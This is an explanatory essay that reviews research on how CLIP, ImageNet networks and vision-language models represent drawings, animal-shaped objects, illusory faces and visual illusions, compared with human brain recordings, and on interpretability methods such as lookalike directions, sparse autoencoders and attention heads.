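CLIP-style models learn from web images and the text that accompanies them, and those images include drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such images are in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images and captions from the web. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 million. The researchers labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to sort the rest.

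Images were sorted into natural images and renditions mainly by texture. Those with fine texture, such as photographs and high-quality computer renderings, counted as natural. Sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. This differs from the distinction between a thing and its depiction. Under these rules, a naturalistic film poster and a road sign with a walking figure are both natural, while a sculpture among real objects is ambiguous. The rules don't mention toys, but a plush dog would probably count as natural because it has plenty of fine texture.

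The researchers cared more about clean groups than complete ones, so they made the classifiers strict. On 3,000 test images, about 95% of those classified as natural were natural, and 98% of those classified as renditions were renditions. But the classifiers found only 44% of the natural images and 41% of the renditions. Two other labellers rechecked the test set, and the majority verdict agreed with the original label for 93% of the images.

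| Collection | Setting | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, without near-duplicates | default | 60.7% | 13.9% | 25.4% |
| LAION, without near-duplicates | strict | 28.4% | 7.9% | 63.7% |
| ImageNet training set | default | 89.2% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet training set | strict | 36.0% | 0.4% | 63.6% |

Even the strict setting finds about 16 million renditions in LAION. It also finds some 5,000 in ImageNet, despite the instruction to collect only photographs.

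Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained new CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. A model trained only on natural images correctly classified 39.7% of natural test images but only 17.8% of renditions. A model trained on a random sample of LAION scored 37.0% on natural images and 39.6% on renditions. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, the scores were 39.0% and 40.8%. Models trained only on natural images also lagged on renditions with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. This is good evidence that CLIP recognises drawings largely because it was trained on many drawings, and not because it generalises from photographs. Natural images helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given score.

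These scores all measure whether the model names the subject correctly, not whether it also detects that the image is a drawing. One of the simpler sorting methods gives a hint about the latter. It left an existing CLIP model unchanged and assigned each image to the group whose average embedding was most similar to its own. With three groups to choose from, it correctly sorted 78% of natural images and 62% of renditions. Information about texture can therefore be recovered from CLIP's embeddings, though this method does so far from perfectly.

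Surveys of training data can show whether a model had examples of a distinction and a reason to learn it. Millions of drawings with captions such as "a sketch of a horse" would give a model both. But the LAION survey sorted only images, so it doesn't show how often the captions named the medium. Counting training images also can't show what a model learned. To find that out, researchers have to test the model or examine its internal representations, for instance by looking for a direction that runs from real things to lookalikes.

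### Changing the mixture

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on images whose mix of styles they controlled. They started with mostly natural images and added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles. They then tested the models on 15 kinds of object, including lions and pizzas, in one of these styles.

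Models trained on natural images identified 19.5% of the sketches. Adding images in all the other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, so variety helps even with a style the model has never seen. Models that had also seen sketches of those 15 kinds of object reached 44.3%, so variety didn't fully make up for the missing examples. Clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, and sketches helped most with clip art. Infographics and doodles helped little and sometimes made results slightly worse.

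Adding sketches of the other 330 kinds of object lowered the score slightly, to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut. If a model has seen sketches of horses and chairs but never of lions, it may learn that a sketch is unlikely to show a lion. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, the score rose to 36.9%, which supports their explanation. Ordinary classifiers showed the same bias.

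If they are right, the difference between a sketch and a photograph affected the models' answers, but unhelpfully. The result also complicates the example of the three horses. Tracking the medium doesn't help a classifier when every kind of object appears in every medium, but real collections are less balanced. Hendrycks and colleagues found renditions of strawberries easier to obtain than renditions of radiators, and Cai and colleagues had trouble finding artworks of headphones and beer mugs. When the medium helps predict the subject, even training on plain labels can lead a network to register the medium.

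Kempf and colleagues also tested the effect of captions directly. In their main experiments, about half the captions for the added images named the medium, as in "a sketch of a lion", and the rest used neutral words such as "image" or "picture". The embeddings of doodles were grouped apart from those of the other styles. When they trained a model with only neutral captions, the doodle embeddings mixed better with the rest, as we would expect from the example of the three horses.

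The better mixing did not help the model with neutral captions recognise new kinds of object in doodles. It identified 0.7% of them, compared with 1.7% for the model with both types of caption, although both models identified about half of the doodles of familiar kinds. The earlier layers of the model with neutral captions still processed doodles differently from other images, using fewer of the same neurons, which anyone who examined only its final embeddings could have missed.

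## Animal-shaped objects and accidental faces: networks compared with people

A mug shaped like a cow has a cow's face and legs, but people drink from it like any other mug. A network can't use style to tell a photograph of the mug from a photograph of a cow, so the mug is a harder test than the drawings and paintings in most collections of depictions.

### The cow-shaped mug

In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with photographs of nine animals, nine ordinary objects and nine animal-shaped lookalikes. Each lookalike matched one of the animals in appearance and one of the objects in function. One set of three was a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, and another was a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring.

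The researchers used the same 27 images in three ways. Volunteers arranged them on a screen by similarity, without being told what kind of similarity mattered. Sixteen people viewed them in an fMRI scanner while answering one of two questions, "does this image depict a living animal?" or "does this image look like an animal?" For the cow mug, the correct answers are no and yes. The researchers also ran the images through VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, two convolutional networks from the mid-2010s trained to assign ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

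A scan measures activity at many points in the brain, and a network produces a list of numbers, but nobody knows which point should correspond to which number. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing how similar the images' activity patterns are within each system. For each pair of images, researchers correlate the two activity patterns and subtract the result from 1, which gives a distance that is 0 for identical patterns and larger for less similar ones. They do this separately for the brain and the network, then compare the two lists of distances.

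Here is a made-up example with three images. The last two columns show idealised patterns. In the animal pattern, the cow mug is grouped with the cow, and in the object pattern it is grouped with the mug.

| Pair of images | Network | Brain region | Animal pattern | Object pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and cow mug | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cow and mug | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow mug and mug | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

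The network's column correlates at 0.99 with the object pattern and −0.40 with the animal pattern. The brain region's column correlates at 0.96 with the animal pattern and −0.24 with the object pattern. The two columns correlate at −0.13 with each other, so the network and the brain region organise the images differently. Across the 351 pairs in the real experiment, the two idealised patterns were almost independent (r = 0.07).

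| 2019 results | Fit to animal pattern | Fit to object pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| VGG-19 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.01 | 0.55 |

People considered both resemblance and function, but gave more weight to what the things were. The networks' final layers grouped the lookalikes with the objects and did not show the animal pattern at all. Bracci and colleagues found the opposite in ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain important for recognising objects. Activity there fitted the animal pattern significantly better than the object pattern, even while the volunteers answered that the cow mug was not a living animal.

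The front part of this region still distinguished lookalikes from animals to some extent. It also carried information linking each lookalike to the matching animal, such as the cow mug to the cow, but not reliably to the matching object. The networks' final layers linked each lookalike to both.

### Animal first, mug later

An fMRI scan averages brain activity over seconds, so it can't show whether the brain groups the mug with the cow immediately or only after some processing. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) showed the same 27 images to 30 people while recording EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. For each moment after an image appeared, they trained classifiers to identify the kind of image from the EEG signals.

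The classifiers' accuracy in separating animals from ordinary objects first peaked about 104 milliseconds after the image appeared. They separated lookalikes from ordinary objects almost as well, peaking at about 108 milliseconds. They were much worse at separating lookalikes from animals for most of the period from 80 to 272 milliseconds. Later, the lookalikes fell roughly midway between animals and objects, and the question the volunteers were answering mattered only at that stage. The best accuracy was only about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, but the pattern was consistent across both tasks.

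The volunteers' early brain activity grouped the mug with the cow. But when asked whether the image showed a living animal, they still answered correctly for 93% of the lookalikes, on average about 0.7 seconds after the image appeared.

The timing is also evidence about why networks differ from the brain. VGG-19 and GoogLeNet are feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only, while the brain also has many feedback connections. If the animal grouping depended on feedback, it should build up gradually. It was strong from the start, so Chen and colleagues argue that missing feedback can't explain why networks lack it. The argument isn't quite conclusive, because the animal pattern's advantage was clearest at 160 to 200 milliseconds, which may leave time for some feedback. But an experiment with an artificial network also supports their conclusion.

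### Retraining a network to see the cow

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tried to produce the animal grouping in AlexNet, a small convolutional network from 2012. They retrained its last two layers on animals, objects and lookalikes. They trained one version to give lookalikes the same label as animals, and another to give them the same label as ordinary objects. They then tested the networks on 99 images not used in training, 33 of each kind.

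They also tested several other differences between brains and networks that might explain the animal grouping:

| Network | Fit to animal pattern | Fit to object pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as objects | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Retrained to sort animals from objects, without lookalikes | 0.03 | 0.53 |
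| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Trained on images with misleading textures | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Trained on categories common in daily life | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| AlexNet with added feedback connections | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| CLIP's image network | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Only training on lookalikes labelled as animals reversed the grouping. It also raised the network's correlation with brain activity in the front part of the cortical region from 0.08 to 0.18. Every alternative matched that region significantly less well. Duyck and colleagues suggest that people acquire the animal grouping in a similar way, since infants handle cuddly toys and other animal-shaped objects, often before they see the real animals. They add that evolution could have had the same effect, because failing to recognise a lion is more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one.

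This shows that labels can produce the animal grouping, but it is weaker evidence about where people get theirs. The retrained networks had only two outputs, one for each label, and the correlation between two pairs of numbers can only be 1 or −1. At the final layer, any two images therefore count as identical if the same label scores higher for both, and as opposite if not. A fit of 0.57 to the animal pattern means little more than that the network had learned its task and still made mistakes on new images. The layer before it showed the same trend, but more weakly. The closer match with the brain is not very surprising either, since the 2019 scans had already shown that this region fits the animal pattern, and a network trained to produce that pattern should resemble the region more.

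The failures are more informative. A network that learned to sort animals from objects without training on lookalikes still put the lookalikes mostly with the objects. Adding feedback connections to AlexNet made almost no difference, which supports the argument from the EEG timing.

CLIP was the exception, because its embeddings placed the lookalikes as close to the animals as to the objects. Training on captions therefore stopped the lookalikes from being grouped with objects but didn't group them with animals instead. Results for CLIP on RoLA, a dataset of real things and lookalikes, seem to conflict with this. Duyck and colleagues also tried a captioning program built on CLIP, which described the cow mug as a coffee cup "with a cow on it". They consider this a good description, though it would fit a mug with a printed cow equally well. Of the nine lookalikes from the 2019 experiment, seven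 had captions that mentioned both an animal and an object, but only four were captioned as animal-shaped objects, and one of the other captions was "A large owl is sitting on a table."

### Does the network know that the mug is not a cow?

How a system groups objects doesn't necessarily show what it believes about them. People's visual cortex grouped the cow-shaped mug with the cow, even though they knew it was a mug. Similarly, an ImageNet network could group it with other mugs without representing that it isn't a cow or isn't alive.

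One simpler explanation for the same grouping is texture. Glazed pottery doesn't look like fur, and networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Training AlexNet on images with misleading textures raised the share of its decisions that followed shape over texture from 43% to about 73%, yet it still grouped the lookalikes with the objects. Texture is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it.

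Backgrounds are another possible explanation. In the 2019 scans, early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, fitted neither pattern, which suggests that no trivial difference sorted the 27 images into groups. The training images in the 2024 experiments are more worrying, because the animals and ordinary objects came from an existing collection while the lookalikes came from a Google image search. Such a search may return many product photographs with plain backgrounds, and a network could learn to recognise those backgrounds instead of the lookalikes.

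The most serious alternative explanation is that ImageNet's labels are narrow. They include "coffee mug" but not "alive". A classifier that learns to label mugs of every design as mugs will group the cow mug with them, even if it has no notion of living things. Bracci and colleagues suggest that this training might explain why the networks did so well. The network retrained to sort animals from objects is a partial answer to this objection, because its labels did concern animals. But the researchers retrained only its last two layers, so it still relied on visual features first learned for ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

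The networks' final layers placed each lookalike closer to the animal it resembled than to other animals, and closer to the kind of object it was than to other objects. For a cow-shaped mug, they therefore contained information about both "cow" and "mug", which is part of what the functional version of Wollheim's twofoldness requires. But these experiments don't show that the networks also encoded which of the two was really there.

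### The face in the wall socket

People can see a lookalike where nobody designed one. Face pareidolia is seeing a face in something that has none, such as a wall socket or a piece of fruit.

In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) used 32 photographs of objects with illusory faces. They paired each with a similar photograph of the same kind of object without a face, and added 32 photographs of human faces. People rated how easily they could see a face in each photograph, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 9.96 for the human faces, 6.27 for the illusory faces and 0.70 for the matched objects.

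The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 22 people using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment. About 160 milliseconds after an image appeared, illusory faces produced a response more like the one to human faces than matched objects did. By about 260 milliseconds, illusory faces were grouped with ordinary objects. Wardle and colleagues interpret this as a sensitive face detector making a mistake that the brain corrects in about a quarter of a second. People still see the face after this correction.

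The shift may be smaller than the word "correction" suggests. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalysed the recordings by comparing them with two idealised patterns, one grouping illusory faces with human faces and the other grouping them with objects. The fit to the face pattern peaked at 165 milliseconds with a correlation of only 0.08, and the fit to the object pattern peaked at 255 milliseconds with 0.20. From 130 milliseconds onwards, the object pattern fitted better. Accidental faces therefore differ from animal-shaped objects, which the early response grouped firmly with animals. That may be because a cow mug has many features of a cow, while a socket has little more than the arrangement of a face.

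Gupta and Dobs also asked what kind of training makes a network respond to illusory faces as people do. They trained five networks with the same design on different tasks and showed them the 96 photographs. Networks that had learned to recognise individual people, but not to sort objects into categories, hardly grouped illusory faces with real ones. Networks that had learned object categories grouped them together more, and also matched the MEG recordings better, with peak correlations of 0.13 to 0.14 compared with 0.07 to 0.08.

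The researchers had expected a network trained on both tasks to match the brain best, but it did no better than the network trained only on object categories. However, when they covered parts of each image to find out which mattered, only the network trained on both tasks relied especially on the "eyes" to classify an illusory face as a face. Earlier research suggests that people rely on the eyes too. This similarity offers some support for the idea that pareidolia results from being good at recognising both faces and objects, but the comparison with the brain recordings does not.

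### Why face detectors miss them

For *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues collected 5,000 web images in which people see illusory faces and marked where each face was. They judged 47% of the faces to be accidental rather than designed, so the dataset includes both kinds of lookalike.

They then tested a smaller and a larger version of RetinaFace, a leading face detector. The scores are average precision, which Westlake and colleagues also used to score the detection of people in artwork.

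| Additional training (2024) | Smaller detector | Larger detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Without special training, the detectors missed most of the faces that people see in objects. Training on animal faces helped considerably, even though the dataset contains no real animal faces. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that this training closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. Their figures support this estimate for the larger detector, but for the smaller one the training closed less than a third of the gap. The researchers suggest that people see faces in things partly because their ancestors had to spot animals as well as other people.

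A low score here isn't necessarily a fault, since a program that counts people in a crowd should ignore a socket that looks like a face. But ignoring it doesn't show that the program can tell an illusory face from a real one, because it may never have detected the resemblance. Parron calls a similar response in animals independence, where an animal reacts to the colours in a picture without connecting them to anything depicted. The detector trained on both animal and illusory faces provides better evidence, because it detected the illusory faces and its internal representations grouped them with animal faces and apart from human ones. This shows that it distinguished illusory faces from human faces, but not that it distinguished them from the faces of real animals.

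### Asking a model what kind of face it is

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested six small vision-language models from 2024 or earlier on images from the same dataset. They asked the models directly whether each illusory face was human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Their main analysis used faces that people had judged to look nonhuman.

The researchers also made three controls from each photograph: a piece of background, a version of the face cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a patch of the face's average colour. A model that answers "human" because of the face should give that answer less often for the controls. The table gives the percentage of "human" answers on 400 photographs, with "human" defined as "a human face".

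| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL called the illusory faces human about equally often, but for different reasons. LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the face, since it answered "human" less often when the face was gone. Qwen2-VL also called every plain patch of colour human, and when asked simply to describe 20 such patches, it described a person in each.

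The question was about what kind of face the image resembled, so the answer "human" isn't necessarily a mistake about whether a person is there. Qwen2-VL's descriptions are more clearly wrong, because they mention people in images that contain nothing.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 the category names without definitions, it labelled 11% of the illusory faces as human, compared with 17% of the background pieces. When they added that the image might contain a face-like pattern, it labelled 96% of the illusory faces and every patch of plain colour as human. Testing with only one wording would have given a badly misleading impression of what the model can detect.

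Wording also affects how models interpret drawings. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested 12 models on 29 images that people can see in two ways, including the duck-rabbit that Gombrich discussed. On average, the models gave "duck" a probability of 61%. Replacing the labels with synonyms raised this to 81%, while changes to brightness, colour or resolution usually had little effect. When the researchers tinted images so strongly that only a single colour remained, most models still had similar preferences, which must therefore have come mainly from the words.

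### Illusions and images that only resemble them

Rostamkhani (2024), in *Illusory VQA*, built a larger test from four sets of illusion images, of digits, clothing, animals and written characters, and found that models perceived them differently from people. Further training and blurring the images first both improved the models' performance. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves the broad shapes, so at least some of the failures probably came from processing the images at the wrong scale rather than from misunderstanding illusions.

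*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 5,548 questions about 1,051 images. The questions covered whether an illusion was present, what caused it and what the image really contained. The best model in January 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 80.6% on true-or-false questions and 76.8% on multiple-choice questions, but people did better. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

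High scores on such tests can also come from familiarity. Famous illusions appear all over the web with their explanations, so a model may have learned that two lines with arrowheads at their ends are the same length, however they look. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested vision-language models on images that resemble illusions but are not, and found that the models reported illusions anyway. If someone draws the lines with arrowheads so that one really is longer, a model that calls them equal has recognised the type of picture and repeated the usual explanation without comparing the lines.

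Instructions may affect this too, since mentioning an illusion in the question can lead a model to give the textbook answer. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) addresses this problem by presenting classic illusions under a graded series of instructions. A test could combine the two approaches by asking each question about both the real illusion and a lookalike that isn't an illusion, first without mentioning illusions and then with a warning. A model that compares the lines should give different answers for the two drawings under either instruction.

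## What can be read from the inside of vision models

How a vision-language model classifies an illusory face can depend on the wording of the question. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining what a network computes from the image alone. If images of toy dogs and living dogs have systematically different embeddings, that difference should not depend on the words the model uses to describe it.

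### A direction from real things to lookalikes

In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for a difference in how CLIP represents real things and lookalikes. They collected a dataset of about 1,200 images, roughly 500 of real things and 700 of lookalikes, called RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"). It covers twelve kinds of animal, from cats to scorpions, as well as bikes, cars, houses and airplanes. The lookalikes include toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. The researchers varied colour, material and lighting, so the alligators, for example, include statues in several colours and finishes.

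In the first test, CLIP chose between two captions for each image. The best pair was "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog", with the correct category in place of "dog". CLIP chose correctly for 81% of the images. When the second caption was "A photo of a dog pareidolia", accuracy was only 59%, about the same as calling every image a lookalike. Few people write "pareidolia" in a caption, so the low score probably has more to do with the rare word than with what CLIP can detect in the images.

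The researchers then looked for the difference in the embeddings themselves:

1. For each category, average the embeddings of the real images, and separately average those of the lookalikes.
2. Subtract the first average from the second. The result is a mean-difference vector, an arrow that runs from the real things to the lookalikes.
3. To test a category, leave it out and average the arrows of the other 15.
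4. Compute the cosine similarity between each test image's embedding and this average arrow. If it exceeds a threshold, classify the image as a lookalike.

Subtracting within a category removes what real and toy dogs have in common, and averaging over categories then reduces whatever is specific to dogs or horses.

With invented embeddings of two numbers each, the calculation for dogs and horses looks like this:

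| Category | Average real image | Average lookalike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (20, 4) | (18, 14) | (−2, 10) |
| Horses | (10, 6) | (12, 20) | (2, 14) |

The average difference is (0, 12). We can test it on two images of cats that weren't used to calculate it. A real cat has the embedding (24, 7) and a toy cat has (20, 15). Both vectors have length 25, so their cosine similarities with (0, 12) are 7/25 = 0.28 and 15/25 = 0.60. A threshold of 0.4 classifies both correctly.

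The version of CLIP that Cohen and colleagues used has embeddings of 512 numbers, but the procedure is the same. They also added a multiple of the direction to a caption's embedding, or subtracted it.

| Method | Accuracy on RoLA |
|---|---|
| Calling every image a lookalike | about 58% |
| Best single caption | 69% |
| Best pair of captions | 81% |
| Direction alone | 88% |
| Best pair of captions, shifted along the direction | 94% |
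| Best single caption, shifted along the direction | about 95% |

The last of these methods used a weight of about 0.75 for the direction and 0.25 for the caption. The caption still helps, probably because real dogs match "a photo of a dog" somewhat better than lookalikes do.

The difference is therefore decodable, and it is similar enough across categories that a direction estimated from horses, cars and spiders also works for cats. This is compatible with the finding by Duyck and colleagues that CLIP placed animal-shaped objects as close to animals as to ordinary objects. They compared whole embeddings, and a single direction could still separate a cow from a cow-shaped mug.

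### What the direction might be picking up

Cohen and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the best. They also chose the best step size (how far to shift the captions) for each pair. Both choices inflate the results. The effect is probably small for the direction alone, since choosing one threshold could hardly raise accuracy from 58% to 88% on hundreds of images. The 95% depends on both a threshold and a step size, so I trust its lead over 88% less.

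The paper also contains some errors. It gives the step size for the same pair of captions, with the same accuracies, as 0.4 in one table and 0.04 in another. The smaller value is closer to most of the others. The formula for shifting a single caption has the wrong sign. It adds the lookalike direction to the "real" caption, so a classifier using it would label most lookalikes as real. The experiments presumably used the opposite sign, because they could not have reached 95% otherwise.

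It is less clear what the direction represents. Averaging over categories removes what is specific to alligators but keeps anything most lookalikes share, which could include drawing style or a white background. The direction may also overlap with the texture difference that let Mayilvahanan and colleagues partly sort natural images from renditions.

Cohen and colleagues don't give separate results for toys, drawings and chance resemblances, though these would help. One could also estimate the direction from drawings alone and test it on lifelike toys photographed outdoors. If the direction failed there, it would be mostly a detector of drawing style. Cohen and colleagues tested only one small version of CLIP, so the figures may not carry over to larger models.

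### Moving an embedding along the direction

Researchers can also change an embedding and observe the effect. Subtracting two-thirds of (0, 12) from the invented toy cat's embedding gives (20, 7), which has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the real cat and 0.95 with the original toy. A search for similar images would now return the real cat first.

Cohen and colleagues did this with searches of Conceptual 12M, a collection of about 12 million web images with captions. Paid workers judged whether each of the top five results for each category showed the real thing, a lookalike or something else. Shifting the query "a photo of a real …" away from lookalikes raised the share of correct results from 66% to 83%. When the query was just the category's name, the share of real things rose from 23% to 78%, but a drawing is also a good result for the query "elephant". Results for lookalike queries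 improved too, though the share of correct results for "an image of an object that looks like a …" rose only from 46% to 60%.

The search ranks images by cosine similarity, so subtracting the direction from a query necessarily favours images that lie the other way. The improvement is a second test of the probe on images that the researchers didn't select, which makes it less likely that the direction depends on some oddity of RoLA. The direction could still depend on white backgrounds, which are common around toys across the web.

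Moving a lookalike's embedding too far towards the real side can change what kind of thing it represents. When the researchers moved these embeddings in small steps, about half of the nearest images showed real things after the nearest image first changed. After the third change, nearly all did, but a few showed a different kind of thing.

Cohen and colleagues fed shifted embeddings to a captioning program built on CLIP. For a photograph of a spider, the original caption was "A close-up of a spider's web." Adding the direction twice produced "A spider made from a piece of paper", and adding it four times produced "Handmade sculpture of a spider." Shifting an embedding the opposite way changed "3d rendering of a chameleon on a white background" to "Biological species on a branch". The white background disappeared along with the rendering, as would be expected if the direction includes information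 about backgrounds. The captioning program might also have added the branch because living chameleons usually sit on one. The paper shows only four such series, so it's hard to say how reliably this works.

This intervention shows that the captioning program responds to the direction, but not quite that it relies on the direction for an ordinary image. Adding enough of the direction makes any embedding resemble that of a lookalike, so a program that can describe sculptures at all should then describe a sculpture.

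A stricter test would remove the direction. If *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, then

*e*′ = *e* − (*e* · *u*) *u*

is the embedding *e* without its component along *u*. The invented cats become (24, 0) and (20, 0), which point the same way, so cosine similarity can no longer separate them. Suppose captions of toy cats then lost the word "toy" but still mentioned a cat, and removing random directions had no such effect. That would be good evidence that the program normally uses this direction. Cohen and colleagues report neither the removal nor a comparison with random directions.

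### Sparse autoencoders

To find their direction, Cohen and colleagues had to know which difference they wanted. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that breaks another network's activations into recurring components without any labels. Its encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which most of the numbers are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from that list:

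*f* = ReLU(*W*₁(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*₂ *f* + *b*

*W*₁, *W*₂, *b* and *c* are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises activity in *f*, which keeps most of its numbers at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each number in *f* is a feature, and researchers usually name it after what appears in the images where it is largest. Ideally, a toy dog would activate one feature for "dog" and another for "plush", which would satisfy the functional version of Wollheim's twofoldness.

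Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on CLIP and on DINOv2, a model from Meta that learned from images without text. One CLIP feature was active for photographs of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. CLIP also has neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. DINOv2 had no matching feature for crashes. Its features divided the same examples by visual details, such as crumpled metal in photographs. Stevens and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training on captions made the difference by encouraging it to group a photographed crash with a drawn one.

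The crash feature would be useful for an image search, but it can't by itself distinguish a crash from a cartoon of one, so CLIP would need other features for that. DINOv2's features seem to retain more information about the medium, though it is mixed with information about the subject. These examples come from inspecting features by hand, so we can't tell how typical they are.

Autoencoders also make interventions fairly easy. Researchers change one feature, rebuild the activations, add back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the system. When Stevens and colleagues reduced a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's activations for a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier using those activations chose Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, a program that labels each part of a scene relabelled the sandy areas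 as earth or water and left the rest almost unchanged. Both programs were clearly using the altered features. The same procedure would work for a feature that responds to plush or brushstrokes.

Finding one may require different training images, because these autoencoders were trained on ImageNet, which contains few drawings. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared simple classifiers trained on DINOv2's embeddings with ones trained on autoencoder features. On ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions that Hendrycks and colleagues built, accuracy was 75% with the embeddings and 66% with the features, so the autoencoder evidently lost something that helps to recognise cartoons, toys and sculptures. The features gave higher accuracy on three sets of photographs. They also did slightly better on pencil sketches,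 63% against 62%, which doesn't fit well with the obvious explanation for the loss, that the autoencoder was trained on photographs.

### How far to trust a feature's name

A feature can also be narrower than its name. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a CLIP feature called "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to fur. To tell which, they take two slightly offset crops of a photograph and compare where the feature is active in the area the crops share. The activity should stay on the fur if the feature responds to fur, but it often moves if the feature depends on the wider scene. When they removed these two groups of features from CLIP, they found that the stable features mainly carried fine spatial detail and the others carried information about the whole image. Similarly, a feature called "toy" could respond only to felt or shiny plastic, and so miss a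 toy with realistic fur.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested features with pairs of images that differ in only one respect. An image generator changed, for example, a bird's plain breast to a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. A feature for spots should become active after this edit, but a feature that matched the label "spotted" only because spotted birds tend to perch in trees should not.

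The two kinds of evidence sometimes diverged. For one common type of autoencoder, adding more features (up to about 2,000) improved the match with human labels of birds, but the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Linear probes on the original embeddings also recovered considerably more of the labelled attributes than the autoencoders' features did, even when the researchers combined several features. A probe is therefore probably the better way to find out whether CLIP encodes a particular difference, such as the one between dogs and toy dogs. Edited pairs would help with this too. An editor could turn a living dog in a photo into a plush one without changing the carpet or lighting, which would remove most of the doubts about the RoLA direction.

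In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. All of the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation. To measure how interpretable the features were, they had a language model guess what a feature stood for from captions of image patches, then predict its activity on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This score did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures of feature quality, and most of those measures did not correlate strongly with one another. Some low scores may be due to the captions, which lose visual detail. Even so, good reconstruction is not enough to show that a feature means what its name suggests.

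### Attention heads for colour, texture and film grain

The larger versions of CLIP in these studies are vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between patches. The final embedding is a sum of contributions from the heads and other components, so researchers can examine each contribution separately.

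Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, found that the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder have most of the direct effect on the embedding. In the version they studied most closely, these layers have 64 attention heads. For each head, they searched a list of about 3,500 descriptions for the ones that best explained how that head's contribution varied between images.

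Some attention heads seem to specialise in style. The top descriptions for one were all patterns or techniques, including pointillism and basket weave. Another head's descriptions included sepia and black-and-white photographs. Other heads are harder to label. One had "Photo with grainy, old film effect" and "Detailed illustration" among its descriptions, but also a beach sunset and the number 10. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) introduces a score for how consistently a head's descriptions fit a single concept.

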